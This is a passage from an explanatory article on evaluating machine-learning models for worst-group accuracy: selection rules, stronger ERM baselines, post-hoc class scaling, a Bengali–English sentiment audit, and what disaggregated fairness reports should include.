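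A comparison between methods can therefore mislead if the methods used different selection rules or one was tuned more. In these experiments, ERM reached 79.7% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 47.8% for the tuned ERM network in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. A new method that scored 75% would look worse than ERM against the first baseline and much better against the second. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) addresses this by selecting every method's model on worst-group accuracy and reporting methods that use group labels throughout separately from those that do not.

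Without group labels, the problem has no general solution. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) points out that any imperfect classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero under some grouping, since one group could consist entirely of its mistakes. A developer therefore has to assume something about the groups. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) assumes that a deliberately biased model will follow the spurious feature. It treats each combination of true label and biased prediction as a stand-in group, then chooses the model with the best balanced accuracy across these groups. This can work for a spurious feature that the biased model has picked up, but not for a group that differs in some other way.

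Even with perfect labels, choosing the best of many models inflates the winner's validation score. Suppose 50 models all have 80% accuracy, as in the earlier example, and make independent errors. Each model's lowest group score averages 71%, but the highest of those 50 lowest scores averages about 78%. Taking the lowest group score biases the result downward and choosing the best model biases it upward. These biases nearly cancel here, but with fewer groups or more models the result could be too high. Only test data not used to choose the winner can show how good it is.

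### What fair comparisons have found

In 2022, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt published one of the largest comparisons, *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*. They tested 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, with more than 340,000 combinations of settings. Each dataset had four groups, defined by two attributes such as race and sex. Tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, matched or beat the specialised fairness and robustness methods, even though they were trained for average performance. Two specialised methods had higher worst-group accuracy on one dataset each, but neither difference was statistically significant.

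The trees also needed less compute and were less sensitive to the rule used to select models. On the largest dataset, 12,000 runs of XGBoost, a popular tree method, took one day on a single processor, while 3,250 runs of one robust method took 58 days of GPU time. When the researchers selected models by CVaR instead of accuracy, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply for some robust methods but stayed high for the trees.

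All the robust methods in the study used neural networks, because their training objectives do not work with standard tree algorithms. The result may therefore reflect the strength of trees on tabular data rather than a weakness of worst-group training. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate these explanations. The study also left out newer pretrained models such as TabPFN. It still supports trying a well-tuned tree ensemble first on tabular data.

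*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) re-ran ERM on images and text with longer training and, for images, more random cropping and flipping. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of the resulting networks with that of an earlier benchmark's ERM networks.

| Dataset | Earlier ERM | Stronger ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.9% |
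| CelebA | 57.6% | 66.5% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 75.6% |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | 76.8% | 86.4% |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Living17 (animals) | 48.0% | 53.3% |

The largest gain was on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose by 34 points with no change in the training objective. The stronger ERM network gets almost the same result as last-layer retraining (DFR), which reaches 75.8%. DFR seems to offer a huge improvement only when compared with the earlier baseline.

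Special methods can still help. To and colleagues replace a network's last layer with 15 small classifiers trained to rely on different features. Added to the stronger ERM network, this raised worst-group accuracy to 94.1% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA, but only to 76.8% on CheXpert, and made almost no difference on CivilComments. They train the classifiers on part of the validation set, so some of the gain on Waterbirds may come from that set's better-balanced groups, as Hill and colleagues found for last-layer retraining.

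#### Adjusting a model after training

A developer can also raise worst-group accuracy without retraining. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) multiply the model's score for each class by a constant, which they choose for that class using validation data with group labels. If a network gives a photograph a score of 0.35 for blond and 0.65 for not blond, doubling the first score changes the prediction to blond. The table shows worst-group test accuracy before and after scaling.

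| Dataset | ERM | ERM, scaled | Group DRO | Group DRO, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5% | 82.8% | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds | 76.3% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| CivilComments | 54.5% | 65.5% | 67.7% | 68.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 34.5% | 35.7% | 33.7% | 36.0% |

On CelebA, scaling closes most of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The worst group there is blond men, and predicting "blond" more often raises accuracy for them. Scaling helps less on Waterbirds, probably because the background misleads the model about both kinds of bird. Predicting "waterbird" more often raises accuracy for waterbirds on land but lowers it for landbirds on water.

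Scaling moves the model along a trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy without changing what the network has learned. A method that looks better may therefore only be at a different point on the same curve. Seo and Han found that reweighting the classes during training did little more than move the model along this curve on CelebA, so they compare methods by the area under the whole curve. On CelebA, *Just Train Twice* had a worst-group accuracy of 75.1% before scaling, compared with 34.5% for ERM, but the area under its curve was smaller (77.3 compared with 83.0). Group DRO's area was 87.3, so training with group labels did improve the trade-off itself.

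The constants depend on having enough labelled validation data. With 1% of the CelebA validation set, scaled ERM still averaged 79.2% on the worst group, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 3 points to 10.

### What an audit can establish

Outsiders can test a finished system without knowing how its developer trained it. In *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, Lia and Dipta (2026) audited four public language models that classify text as positive or negative. They gave each model 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations, and converted the results to a scale from −1 to 1. The groups were formal literary Bengali and colloquial Bengali.

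| Model | Pairs with opposite results | Mean difference, formal | Mean difference, colloquial |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | 3.6% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Tabularis | 8.6% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| IndicBERT | 20.0% | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| mDistilBERT | 28.7% | 0.46 | 0.38 |

All four models were less consistent on formal Bengali. IndicBERT gave nearly identical scores to the two texts in 58% of the pairs, more than any other model, but gave them opposite sentiments in one pair in five. The audit compares each model's scores across the two languages, not with correct labels, so a difference could come from a mistake in either language or from the translation. It also doesn't show how well products that use these models work. Lia and Dipta cite separate evidence that GPT-4's F1 score for sentiment was about 84% in English and about 67% in languages with little text.

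An audit like this can show that a particular system did worse for one group on particular data, but explaining why is much harder. Lia and Dipta suggest that compression, which makes a model smaller, may explain mDistilBERT's reversals. But Tabularis is also compressed and had far fewer reversals, and the models also differ in their training data.

#### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Even the best possible model usually performs differently on different groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyses several ways groups can differ, such as in their inputs or in how common the outcome is. The best possible predictions don't guarantee equal performance in any of these cases.

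Suppose a diagnostic model is right on 95% of clear-cut cases and 65% of borderline ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. If 80% of group A's cases are clear-cut but only 40% of group B's are, the model's accuracy is 89% for A and 77% for B. To check whether the mix of cases explains this gap, an auditor can reweight the whole population to match group B's mix. The model's accuracy on the reweighted population is also 77%, so the mix explains the gap.

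Pfohl and colleagues applied this kind of check to census data. Differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income, but generally not in predicting who has public health insurance. They warn that the check cannot be used to tell a good model from a bad one. In the diagnostic example, a better model might be right on 85% of borderline cases, but the reweighted comparison would give the same reassuring result for both models.

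The test data can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a hospital records a disease only in patients whom doctors send for a test, and doctors tend to overlook sick patients from one group. A model could fit the records as well as possible and still underestimate that group's risk. An audit using the same records would not reveal the error.

An audit therefore cannot show that training for average performance caused a gap. The group's outcomes may be harder to predict, its training data may be scarce, or the developer may have trained the model poorly, as the chest X-ray results illustrate. To isolate the effect of the objective, someone has to train models that differ only in their objective, with the same data, architecture, tuning effort and selection rule, and repeat the runs to allow for chance. Outsiders rarely have the access to do this. Imana and colleagues could measure the effect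 of Meta's advert correction only because they could switch it on and off.

### What a report should contain

Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, argue that evaluators should document the choices behind group-by-group results, because those choices affect the conclusions. For a model that serves several groups, a report should include:

- every group's score, with an interval
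- the average score and the weights behind it
- an estimate of the best score the same kind of model could reach on each group
- the number of training, validation and test examples from each group
- the selection rule, including how many models the developer tried and whether the choice used group labels.

Here is what the main figures might look like for a model that serves three hospitals.

| Hospital | Test patients | Accuracy (95% interval) | Best separate model |
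|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 91% (90–92%) | 92% |
| B | 400 | 78% (74–82%) | 79% |
| C | 60 | 83% (72–91%) | 90% |

The average is 89% if every patient counts equally and 84% if every hospital does. Hospital B has the lowest score, but the shared model does almost as well there as a separate one, so giving B more weight in training would probably not help much. Hospital C has the largest shortfall, at seven points, but that amounts to only four patients. The developer should test the model on more of C's patients before changing it to improve results there.
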